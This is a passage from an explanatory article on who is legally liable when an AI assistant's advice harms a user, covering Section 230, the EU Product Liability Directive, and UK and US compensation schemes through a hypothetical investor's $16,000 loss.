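The protection doesn't cover information that the service itself helped to create. A general assistant writes a new answer to each question, so advice such as "put $40,000 into Fund X" seems to come from the service itself. Justice Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court suggested at a 2023 hearing that the law doesn't cover AI-generated content, but his remark wasn't a ruling. The company's best reply is that a model only recombines what other people wrote. This argument is more convincing when an assistant quotes a web page accurately than when it works out an amount for one user.

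Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes the *Bouck* ruling, which let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. It is an early decision that other courts may not follow. A court in Bavaria took a similar view of Google's AI overviews, the summaries above its search results. It found that they contain "independent, new, and substantive statements", according to ASIS, a security professionals' association. If American courts agree, Section 230 will protect AI companies much less than it has protected social media companies.

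### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles part of the product question by expressly covering software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. An assistant launched before then stays under the old rules unless the company later modifies it substantially, which may happen soon.

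The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damaged property and lost data, unless the claimant used them only for work. If the dizzy man has a stroke, he can claim for his treatment and lost wages. Maria can't claim for her $16,000, because the directive's preamble excludes pure economic loss, which means losing money without any injury, damaged property or lost data. A tenant who loses her home through bad legal advice would probably have no claim for the same reason.

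An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

Proving a defect in a language model could be very expensive, so the directive lets courts shift some of the burden to the company. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

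Companies can't exclude or limit this liability by contract. A warning still has some effect, because courts consider a product's presentation and instructions when deciding what safety people could expect. But according to the preamble, warnings alone can't make a defective product safe. A court may also reduce damages if the user was partly at fault.

The directive may still not cover bad advice, because its preamble distinguishes software from information, which is not a product. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper had printed a health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed it had a toxic skin reaction, but the EU's highest court held that the inaccurate tip did not make the newspaper a defective product.

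An AI company will compare its assistant's answers to the newspaper's horseradish tip. The comparison is imperfect because the newspaper only printed a columnist's words, while an assistant generates the advice itself. A court could reasonably decide that a medical chatbot that regularly recommends dangerous doses is defective software. Until one does, it is uncertain whether the directive helps people harmed by an assistant's advice.

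Europeans have to rely on national contract and negligence law to recover financial losses. The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Who pays the injured user

Users usually sue the company that operates the assistant. If a bank or a hospital put the model in its own app, the user can sue that business too, and perhaps the model's developer. Winters has also sued Altman personally, alleging that he took charge of GPT-4o's safety testing and rushed it. A saved copy of the conversation helps the user in any of these suits, because it proves what the assistant wrote and which facts it had.

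A user with a licensed adviser may not need to sue. The contrast is clearest in the UK, where regulated financial advisers must belong to two schemes. The table shows what would happen if Maria lived there.

| Why Maria lost money | Regulated adviser | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable advice from a firm that is still in business | She can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay more than £400,000 | She has to negotiate or sue |
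| Unsuitable advice from a firm that has failed | The Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays up to £85,000 | She joins the company's other creditors |
| Suitable advice, but the market fell | Neither scheme pays | She has no good claim |

The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, which is easier for Maria to argue than a point of negligence law. If she accepts the decision, it binds the firm. British advisers and solicitors in England must also carry professional indemnity insurance. Solicitors' clients can take complaints about poor service to a separate Legal Ombudsman.

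Protection is less complete in the United States. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 if a broker fails and customers' assets are missing, but it doesn't pay for bad advice. Customers with a complaint about a broker can usually take it to FINRA's arbitration service. Most doctors carry malpractice insurance, but most states don't require lawyers to carry it. So an American who used a human professional might also have to sue, though the professional's duties would at least be well established.

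To win against an AI company, Maria would need to prove that it owed her a duty, that it was careless, that she reasonably relied on the answer, and that she would otherwise have kept the $16,000 out of the market. An expert witness on language models could cost more than she lost. A small-claims court would spare her most of that expense, as it did for Moffatt. But California limits individuals' claims there to $12,500, so she would have to give up $3,500.
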